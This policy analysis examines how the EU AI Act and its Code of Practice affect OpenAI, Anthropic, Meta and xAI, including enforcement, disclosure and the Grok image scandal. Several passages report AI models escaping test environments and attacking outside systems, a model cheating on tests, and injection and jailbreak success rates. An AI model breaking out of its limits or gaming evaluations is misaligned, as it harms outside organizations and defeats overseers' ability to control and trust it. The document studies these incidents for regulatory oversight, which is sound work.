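Suppose a university group publishes a test showing that some models can give much more help with a dangerous virus than older tests suggested. A signatory has promised to use evaluations that are at least state of the art, so the older tests may no longer be enough. The Code also gives major improvements in evaluation methods as an example of a reason to update a model's report, and such an update requires a new risk assessment. The company must be able to justify its choice of method if the AI Office asks.

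A signatory can still use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk. It can also argue that its own approach works as well or better. Either way, it has to justify its choice, which a company under a voluntary commitment does not have to do.

Companies that refuse to sign still face some of this pressure, because Article 55 itself contains the "state of the art" wording for evaluations. The Code also applies that wording to safety frameworks and to methods for modeling and estimating risk.

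The pressure is weaker for safeguards than for tests. The Code requires safeguards to be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. A developer that reads about a new filter can therefore more easily defend keeping its old one. But the chapter's introduction says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, so the AI Office could push for the new filter too, though how hard it will push is unknown.

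### Does this give developers a reason to publish less?

A company that publishes a safety technique may have to use it, if publication helps turn the technique into an expectation. The hypothetical misuse test from earlier costs a developer 10 million euros a year and brings it 2 million in benefits. A company that discovers the test could keep it secret, not use it and pay nothing, but if it publishes the test, it may have to run it at a net cost of 8 million euros a year.

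Rivals would face the same expectation, so the inventor would lose fewer sales to them. Even if that halved the net cost, keeping quiet would still be cheaper. But the inventor would have an incentive to publish techniques that pay for themselves, since it would use them anyway, and techniques that cost rivals more than they cost the inventor.

A signatory's reports to the AI Office must describe the safeguards it uses and the results of all relevant tests. The AI Office has to keep trade secrets confidential, so it can't pass a technique on to other developers. A signatory also might not have to report a method it invented but never used.

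A better reply is that developers are not the only ones who invent safety techniques. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes also publish safety tests, and they don't have to run them on commercial models afterwards. The Code also bars signatories from retaliating against outside evaluators for publishing findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. Under the chapter, a company that finds a more efficient way to achieve the same safety has advanced the state of the art. A developer with a cheap method therefore has a reason to publicize it, since it may otherwise have to use an expensive one that somebody else invented.

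So the worry seems justified for expensive techniques that only one developer has found, but weak for most others. No one has measured whether companies have published less since the Code appeared, and doing so would be difficult because companies also withhold research for commercial reasons.

The Code's limited public disclosure requirements may be a bigger problem. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material. CSET criticizes this for reducing public scrutiny. It also makes safety techniques harder to copy, because a developer in another country can't learn much from a detailed report that only the AI Office has read.

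### What the leading developers already did

Soder and Prović think the Code mainly gives legal weight to norms that were already emerging. They note that the framework required by the safety chapter mirrors policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, but adds details such as risk thresholds fixed in advance. Leading developers had also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to test models before release and to halt development if they couldn't ensure safety.

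CSET, by contrast, wrote that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The two assessments are compatible because leading companies commonly had measures in the Code's general categories, but these were usually less thorough than the Code requires. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism.

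Sharing non-public safety information with the government was also rare under the White House promises. The Code makes it routine for every signatory with a systemic-risk model. This is probably where the Code adds the most beyond what companies would have done anyway, since they gain little commercially from sending a regulator an unredacted account of their models' dangers. The Code probably adds the least by requiring companies to have a safety framework, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic.

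A good estimate would need to compare the same practices before and after enforcement. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) could provide the baseline. Published three weeks before the duties took effect, it compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. Some of those practices may have been adopted because companies expected the law.

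### A year of duties without penalties

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models released before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This extra time matters little for commercial chatbots, whose developers have mostly replaced the models of early 2025, but it matters more for downloadable models, which people can keep using for years.

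The first year tested how well developers would comply with a legal duty that carried no penalty. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many had provided only sketchy summaries of their training data or none at all. Writing a summary costs far less than securing a data center, though it may expose a company to copyright claims. If many companies neglected the summaries, there is little reason to think they all carried out the more expensive safety duties, where outsiders would find it harder to notice a failure.

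EU law now allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The 15 million figure therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could owe up to 600 million. For that developer, a safety test with a net cost of 8 million is worth running if skipping it carries more than about a 1.3% yearly chance of the full fine.

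The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate models itself, and restrict or recall them. It can fine a company for refusing to answer a request for information, even if the company has done nothing else wrong.

The AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one for each model that exceeded the systemic-risk threshold in July 2025, and developers have released many more since. The unit can't repeat every safety test, so it has to rely heavily on what companies report. In an open letter described in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check them.

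The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

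The choice of topics is sensible, especially weight security, for which there was very little public evidence. A regulator that can read confidential answers may be able to distinguish a company that keeps its work private from one that has done nothing.

### Does the Act cover models that are still in testing?

The first serious dispute over enforcement concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole Code. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

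Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk describes further questions in November about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

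Signing the Code did not ensure that OpenAI reported every incident. In May 2026, its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a report the Act required. The Commission could not yet impose a fine.

It is unclear whether the Act covers accidents during testing. The Commission says the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 partly supports this, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

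However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (legal text on Springlex), so Article 55 arguably doesn't apply to them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions.

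Two details could narrow the exemption. The first is what counts as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this can happen when a developer builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses don't count, unless the model is one with systemic risk. A company that uses an unreleased model to write its software every day might therefore already fall under the Act, though it probably wouldn't if the model had only run in tests.

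The second detail is which models caused the incidents. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU during the test, OpenAI could hardly argue that it was a research model not yet on the market. The argument would be stronger for an unreleased model.

The Code could help the Commission here, because its signatories accepted that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether the companies have kept these commitments. But fines are for breaking the Act, and a voluntary code can't extend the Act to a model that the law exempts.

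The Commission had announced no formal finding or fine under these rules by 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Developers therefore have no completed case to help them judge how likely a fine is, or whether attacks that begin inside a company's own test environment can lead to one.

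## Does EU law reach Meta, which refused to sign the Code?

On 18 July 2025, two weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, Meta announced that it would not sign the Code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," said Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer. As Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kaplan objected that the Code creates legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures go far beyond the scope of the Act. He also warned that the Code would hold back European companies that want to build on the most capable models.

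Meta did not break the law by refusing to sign the Code. It would do so only if it neglected its duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act.

### Were the objections sound?

Kaplan's objection about scope had some merit. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators or set a number of days for reporting a serious incident, and the Code adds requirements on both.

But most of the Code's safety chapter only explains how to assess and reduce risks that the Act already covers. A developer that finds a five-day deadline excessive can decline to sign and argue for a different one.

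The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because Meta probably faces more uncertainty now than it would have as a signatory. A company outside the Code has less guidance on what the AI Office will accept, and the Commission had warned such companies to expect more inspections. By not signing, Meta did avoid the risk of being accused of breaking the Code's specific commitments. Signatories can't be certain that they comply either, and the meaning of "state of the art" is open to dispute.

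Meta refused to sign even after the Commission had clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). If Meta had objected only to the copyright chapter, it could have signed the other two.

Other companies had similar complaints and signed anyway. Kaplan said Meta shared the concerns of European businesses that wanted more time to comply. Mistral AI signed the Code even though its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined other executives in asking the EU to pause the Act for two years. Google signed too, although Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the Act and the Code risked slowing AI development in Europe. The complaints alone don't explain Meta's refusal. Meta may have expected little goodwill in return for a signature, since the Commission had fined it 200 million euros under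 a different digital law three months earlier.

### What Meta still owes

Meta must provide the Article 53 documentation for every general-purpose model it offers in the EU, and must also meet the Article 55 safety duties for those with systemic risk. Its maximum fine would be close to 5 billion dollars, based on 2024 revenue of about 165 billion. The safety test from the earlier example, which has a net cost of 8 million dollars, is therefore worth running if skipping it carries even a 0.2% yearly chance of the full fine.

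Muse Spark, the first model in Meta's current series, probably counts as a systemic-risk model. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods match the capabilities of its older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. That does not necessarily put Muse Spark below the threshold of 10^25 operations, because Meta could have used the saved computation to make it more capable.

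Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a document that Article 53 requires, allows a rough check. Meta gives the amount of training data as more than 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of data) each for text, for images and video, and for audio. A common rule of thumb is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model trained on 30 trillion tokens reaches 10^25 operations if it uses about 56 billion parameters for each token, which is not especially large for a leading model. This estimate assumes that Meta trained on all of the data once, and it is not a legal classification.

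### Open or closed weights

Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that the Article 53 exemption for free and open-source models applies only if the developer releases the model under a genuine open license and makes its weights, architecture and usage information public. People who build on such a model can look up much of what its developer would otherwise have to tell them.

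This reasoning fails for models with systemic risk, which is why the exemption doesn't cover them. Publishing the weights tells people how a model is built, but it doesn't make the model less useful for a cyberattack. Publication can increase the danger, because an attacker can run a downloaded copy where the developer can't monitor it and train the safeguards away.

Meta publishes the weights of only some of its models. It kept the first Muse Spark closed but published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and had not decided about version 1.3. Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, on 12 October without saying whether it would publish the weights.

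Constantin writes that this decision determines what Meta owes under the Act for Muse Wonder, but that is true only if the model falls below the systemic-risk threshold. That seems unlikely, since Meta says the model matches ChatGPT and Claude. Above the threshold, Meta owes the full documentation whatever it decides. Publishing the weights would then make it harder for Meta to comply, because it would still have to reduce the risks but could no longer monitor how people use the model.

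The choice does affect the paperwork for small models. By the same rule of thumb, Muse Glimmer would have to be trained on more than 55 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so Meta can probably skip two sets of documents for it. Meta still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Mondaq, a publisher of legal analysis, confirms that the summary requirement covers models under open-source licenses.

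### The training-data summary

Meta's summary is the best evidence that the mandate has changed Meta's behavior. In March 2026, Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) found that none of the major developers had published such a summary, more than six months after the Commission had provided a template. OpenAI and Google, which had signed the whole Code, were as late as Meta.

Meta updated its summary for Muse Spark on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine developers. That month, Maynard, who keeps a dataset of these summaries, counted seven providers with summaries, including Meta but not Anthropic, Amazon or Mistral, which had all signed the Code. *Enforcement day is here!* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that the lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August. The lab found 80 in a later count.

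This timing suggests that the prospect of fines had more effect than the legal duty alone or signing the Code. Meta also used the Commission's template, which is hard to explain except by EU law.

Meta's answers give little detail, however. Asked to list large public datasets, Meta names none. It describes a mix of public data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Asked which web domains its crawlers collected most from, Meta refers readers to a page for developers.

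The form also has a question on whether the company has signed the Code, and Meta answered "No". Meta then had to describe how it respects copyright holders who opt out of AI training, and it again referred to the page for developers. One would expect a company that hasn't signed the Code to explain its alternative here.

AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the document 54% for transparency (a C) and 49% for usefulness (a D+). The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives most of Anthropic's summaries the same two grades, and OpenAI's only slightly better ones. On this duty, Meta's document scores about as well as the signatories' summaries.

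The lab found Meta's summaries for Muse Spark, Muse Glimmer and Muse Image, but lists none for Muse Wonder. That may not be a violation, because Meta might not need a separate summary if Muse Wonder is an update of an earlier model or Meta doesn't offer it in the EU.

### Meta's safety reports

Meta has published much more about safety than about its training data. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the first Muse Spark. In June 2026, Meta added a report on Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that reasons for longer and uses several agents. On 9 July it published the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which is more than 100 pages long.

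Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 for chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. It could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to a catastrophic chemical, biological or cyber attack. It judged the risk with safeguards to be "moderate or lower" and released the model. Meta didn't describe all of its safeguards, saying this would weaken them.

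Version 1.1 of the model was much harder to misuse than the first version. In one test, jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals, succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 25.2%. In another, attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads succeeded 0.7% of the time, down from 11.9%. Safeguards also mattered more in version 1.1 because the model was better at hacking. It solved 92.9% of the tasks in one cybersecurity benchmark, up from 65.4%.

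EU law may have contributed to these improvements, but there are other good explanations. Version 1.1 was also available to outside developers, who would not want an agent that strangers can hijack. A California law in force since January 2026 also requires large developers to publish safety information.

The assessments also follow Meta's own safety framework, which covers fewer risks than the Code. A signatory must consider harmful manipulation and nuclear and radiological weapons, which are not among the framework's three areas. The test of social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) covers part of the manipulation risk. Meta may have sent the AI Office a fuller assessment in confidence. The public reports alone show that Meta tests its models seriously, but not that it has met Article 55.

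### Did Meta hold products back from the EU?

In 2024, Meta stopped releasing multimodal models in Europe after regulators raised concerns about training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram data. However, Muse Spark entered the EU market on 8 April 2026, the day it was released.

The Muse agent took longer to reach the EU. It is built on Meta's models and can draft emails, plan trips and fill in forms for its user. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September, the date of its *Introducing Muse* (2026). The EU launch followed 90 days later, on 7 December, according to *Meta Muse* (Schock, 2026), which cites Meta's newsroom, and *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026).

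The AI Act is probably not the main reason for the wait, because it doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before they launch a model. According to Schock, the Commission confirmed in late November that Meta had announced the launch, but did not approve it.

Data protection and competition law are more likely causes, because the agent connects to people's email and calendars and works inside WhatsApp. The Commission had also ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Meta may also simply have preferred to launch in a few countries at a time.

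### Has the AI Office questioned Meta?

The AI Office has probably questioned Meta, but no one has publicly confirmed it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not tell Euractiv which developers received the first requests for information in August 2026. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright, and the AI Office is unlikely to have left out a developer of Meta's size that had refused to sign the Code.

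Meta had also given the AI Office a reason to ask about safety. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access by mistake during a cybersecurity test with the company Irregular, then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorized changes (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Irregular blamed a misconfigured test environment and stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

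The publicly known follow-up questions about such incidents went to two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. So far, there is little public evidence that refusing to sign has brought Meta the additional scrutiny the Commission warned of. In the adoption formula, p may have barely changed. Meta could have received confidential requests, but these can't deter other developers that never hear about them.

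### Voluntary requests from Washington and London

In June 2026, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to let the federal government review its models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements in May, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that officials were pressing Meta by email. They could not legally require a review, because the president's executive order of 2 June only invited developers to submit their most capable models for up to 30 days.

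Meta agreed to reviews about six weeks after that report, at a White House meeting on 4 August where, according to Nolan, the companies accepted a voluntary framework. The government did not publish the framework, so outsiders can't check which models it covers or whether Meta has submitted one. The framework reportedly applies only to closed models. If so, Meta could avoid a review by publishing a model's weights, but that would not exempt it from Article 55 in the EU.

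The British data protection regulator, the ICO, also obtained a voluntary promise from Meta. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (24 November 2026) announced that Meta had committed to a monitoring and reporting scheme for the agent, which is meant to let the regulator examine the technology and users' experience as the product develops. Meta had also revised the agent's terms of use in talks with the competition regulator, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026).

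The British scheme concerns privacy, and nothing in the regulator's statement suggests that it covers attacks or loss of control. The scheme is also voluntary only in a limited sense, because the regulator told Meta before the launch what data protection law required and can enforce that law if Meta ignores it.

Meta accepted the American reviews and the British monitoring, so it evidently doesn't refuse all oversight. It may have refused the Code because the Code is public and precise enough for a regulator to check a signatory's conduct against it, while the other arrangements are private or short on detail. Meta's decision may also depend on who is asking, as it seemed to with the White House accord and the Paris Call. The British regulator, for instance, had power over a product that Meta was about to launch.

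### Signs that the mandate has reached Meta

The table lists what would show that the AI Act has changed Meta's behavior, and what had happened by 7 December 2026.

| Sign | Observed? | Other likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary on the EU's template | Yes, for three models | None |
| Public assessment of systemic risks | Partly, under Meta's own framework | California law, practice at rival companies |
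| Changed safeguard | Yes, but with no known link to EU law | Release to outside developers |
| Delayed EU launch | Yes for the Muse agent, no for Muse Spark | Data protection and competition law, gradual rollout |
| Formal finding against Meta under the AI Act | No | Not applicable |

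## Did signing only the safety chapter change what xAI does?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign one of the Code's three chapters, the one on safety and security. Companies that already had a model on the market needed to sign before 1 August, according to Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, so xAI decided at nearly the last moment. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes its reasons. xAI supported AI safety, but it called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach.

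xAI signed the safety chapter, which demands by far the most work, and not the transparency chapter, which offers a standard form to fill in. But Article 55 obliges xAI to do much of the safety work anyway, whereas signing the copyright chapter would have given authors and publishers specific promises to hold xAI to.

xAI must still meet the documentation and copyright duties of Article 53, but without the two chapters it has to find its own way of proving that it does. A little of the required information appears in Grok's model cards, which are public reports on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In August 2025, xAI's list of data sources for Grok 4 included data from users. By July 2026 the list for Grok 4.5 was public data, internal data and other data to which the company "has secured the necessary rights". The new wording appeared less than three weeks before the Commission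 could impose fines, so EU copyright rules may have prompted it. American copyright lawsuits are an equally good explanation. The assurance also doesn't extend to the public data, which may include a great deal of copyrighted text.

### From no safety report to regular ones

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The day before, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". As Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noted, Musk and his team did not mention this in their hour-long demonstration. A week later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that the model had no system card, the safety report that is standard in the industry.

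xAI published the report on 20 August, about three weeks after announcing that it would sign. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the company's safety policy, describes the report as xAI's first model card, so Grok 3 had gone without one. xAI has since published cards with most of its main releases.

| Model | Launch | Card followed after | Tests besides refusals and jailbreaks |
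|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 6 weeks | Biology, chemistry, hacking, lying, persuasion |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | Same day | Broadly as for Grok 4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Same day | Broadly as for Grok 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026 (developers) | 4 weeks | As for Grok 4, plus sabotage and other signs of loss of control |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 6 days | Biology, chemistry, hacking, lying, political bias |
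| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Same day | Biology, chemistry, hacking, lying |

The launch date for Grok 4.20 comes from *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, by the certification company AI CERTs, and is less certain than the others. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5, and Hall's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI is a name xAI now does business under. Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September 2026, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* refers to an official card for it too.

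The first card, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), is the best evidence that the signature mattered. It specifies that xAI tested the versions available to customers "including in the EU", which xAI would have had little reason to mention if the card had no European purpose.

However, the Code did not require xAI to publish this card, since the full report it requires goes to the AI Office in confidence. The Act didn't require the card that summer either, because Grok 4 was on the market before 2 August 2025 and xAI had until August 2027 to make the model comply. Embarrassment over Nolan's article and others like it could have led xAI to publish the card anyway.

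California's law is a poor explanation for the first card, since the governor signed it only at the end of September 2025, but a good one for the later cards. xAI (2025) updated its safety framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect, and the updated version contains an explicit statement of compliance with the law. The cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 don't mention the EU's Code.

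Customers are another possible reason. xAI sells Grok 4.5 through add-ins for Microsoft Word and Excel and through data companies such as Snowflake, whose business clients tend to want documentation. Osmani, a software developer who reviewed the model favorably, wrote that he wanted xAI to publish its safeguards and that doing so would make the case for Grok much stronger. Hall thought the company was repairing Grok's reputation.

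### What xAI copied from its rivals

The cards also show that publication alone can lead a reluctant developer to adopt other organizations' safety tools. For Grok 4, xAI measured persuasion with an OpenAI test in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. It measured flattery with a test from Anthropic and ran its hacking test on free software from the British AISI.

xAI went further with Grok 4.20. According to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI trained the model to reason about its refusal policy, much as OpenAI researchers had described in 2024. It also built an internal auditing tool on top of Petri 2.0, which Anthropic published in 2026. The tool puts a model into invented situations designed to elicit misbehavior, such as sabotaging the company it works for, and counts how often the model misbehaves.

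No law names any of these methods. The Code's requirement for "state of the art" evaluations may have encouraged xAI to look for them. But they were also good tests that were free to download and saved its engineers a lot of work, so xAI had reason to use them even without signing.

### Did the tests lead to a safer model?

xAI's results for Grok 4 included some serious warnings. The consumer version scored 71% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, on which human experts scored 22%. xAI responded with filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons. It did not test for radiological or nuclear risks, arguing that governments restrict the necessary information and materials. The Code requires a signatory to consider those risks, and a reasoned argument of this kind might be enough.

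Grok 4.20 did worse than Grok 4 on some safety tests. In AgentDojo, an attacker plants malicious instructions in the material that an AI agent works with. These attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out crimes such as fraud, Grok 4 complied with 14% of requests and Grok 4.20 with 30%. The comparison is imperfect because xAI ran the Grok 4 tests with a special safety instruction and does not describe an equivalent for the later ones. The Grok 4.20 model card gives only the new figures, so readers have to compare it with the Grok 4 card to notice the change.

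SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) contains neither test, although the company sells this model mainly as an agent. It also lacks the persuasion test and the sabotage audit. The card's stated main purpose is to describe what the model can do. Harmful manipulation and loss of control are two of the four risks that every signatory must consider. xAI may have covered them in its confidential report to the AI Office, but its published testing of them has shrunk since April 2026.

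Some of the improvement in the model cards comes from a change in scoring. On MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, the lying rate fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5. For Grok 4.5, however, xAI used a corrected version of the test that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. This version may well be fairer, but the change makes the drop from 27% to 0.67% impossible to interpret.

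SpaceXAI also revised its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publishing it, to correct results on hacking, self-harm and lying. The company listed the corrections openly, which is more useful than silently replacing the file.

The evidence of progress is better in biology, because an outside company did the testing. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that LatchBio found Grok 4.6 the strongest model it had tested at refusing disguised dangerous requests while still completing routine work. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes an entirely new set of safeguards and a top score of 62.4% on LatchBio's benchmark. So xAI can build competitive safeguards when it decides to. But Grok 4.7 also cheated in about half of Gray Swan's test runs.

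### The image scandal

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, which took only a picture and a few words. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, which dates the scandal from January, lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the victims. Grok's replies were public on X, so victims could find the pictures under their own posts.

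Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, the usual figure for the harm to children. She links to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that estimated the number from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures Grok made in eleven days. The estimate is based on about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could shift it by roughly a fifth in either direction, and the true number for those days could be below 23,000. The nonprofit counted sexualized pictures of people who appeared to be children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. But the estimate leaves out everything Grok made before and after the eleven days.

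Other developers already had safeguards against this. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it published a description of its filters, which check both the request and the finished picture, and of its extra limits on editing photos of children. A year earlier, ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft but not xAI, had promised to follow child-safety principles from the nonprofit Thorn.

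xAI had gone in the other direction and advertised a "spicy" mode for its image and video generator, Grok Imagine. A lawsuit accuses the company of failing to use "industry-standard guardrails", and another accuses it of training on abuse material. These are allegations that a court would have to decide. Vergnolle's own view is that the company removed guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

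Vergnolle also reports that the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three members for most of 2025. This figure comes from a Washington Post article of 2 February 2026 based on internal documents. She compares it with Grok's 83.5 million monthly users, a less reliable figure from a marketing agency. Even with a tenth as many users, three people could not have done much more than react to complaints.

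The episode is relevant to uptake because xAI had already reported having a child-safety filter. Its Grok 4 card of August 2025 listed child sexual abuse material among the requests that its filters reject, but that card covers a model that produces only text. Grok produces pictures through a separate tool, Grok Imagine, and xAI reported no tests of that tool in the card for Grok 4.20, three months after the scandal. The Grok 4.5 card has a new child-safety section, with a perfect score, but that model also produces only text.

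### Who acted, and when

Regulators in several countries responded within days, and X changed Grok in two steps.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | India's IT ministry orders X to review Grok |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents on Grok |
| 9 January | X limits image requests to the Grok account to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
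| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X announces that Grok will stop editing photos of real people into revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act |

The first restriction mainly reduced the number of pictures, since anyone willing to pay could still make them. X introduced the second, which also applied to subscribers, within a week of two countries blocking Grok. Each restriction took X only days to introduce, so neither a missing technique nor a need for long research had been holding it back. But public outrage was growing over the same days, so it is impossible to tell from the dates whether X feared regulators or bad press more.

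The restrictions also worked less well than the announcement suggested. When Reuters reporters tried Grok again after the changes, it still often produced sexualized pictures, even when they told it the person had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined similar requests. On 22 January, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), after testing the app, the website and the account on X. It cited failing content moderation and poor age checks.

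### Three risk reports without Grok

The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to prevent much of this. Very large platforms must identify, analyze and reduce the serious risks their services create, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

X has published three annual risk reports under this law. Vergnolle found that none of them mentions Grok as a potential risk, although Grok runs inside X. She concluded that X should have assessed all three variants of Grok, although X could argue that Grok is a separate service from a separate company. She based this on the legal and technical links between them, which in her view make each variant either part of X or a related system.

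The reports also treat protecting minors mainly as checking ages and limiting children's access to the platform. These measures don't protect a child whose photo someone else uploads. One report describes child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classes its spread as a "low risk item".

This is close to compliance on paper only. X carried out the required exercise every year, using a definition of its service that excluded the most dangerous new feature. A similar problem could arise under the AI Act, because a developer writes its own model report and chooses the scenarios in it. The Code gives the AI Office a right to see test samples, but a sample from a test of text refusals would not have revealed what the image tool could do.

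The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Vergnolle regards it as a test of whether the law can work, since few kinds of content are so plainly illegal. She also notes that the US government is pressing for weaker enforcement. X seems to respond to penalties. In July 2026, dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026) reported that X, after a fine in the millions, had satisfied the Commission for the time being by planning changes, in what appears to be a separate case.

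### The ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned "nudification" systems, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The fine for breaking one of the Act's bans can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

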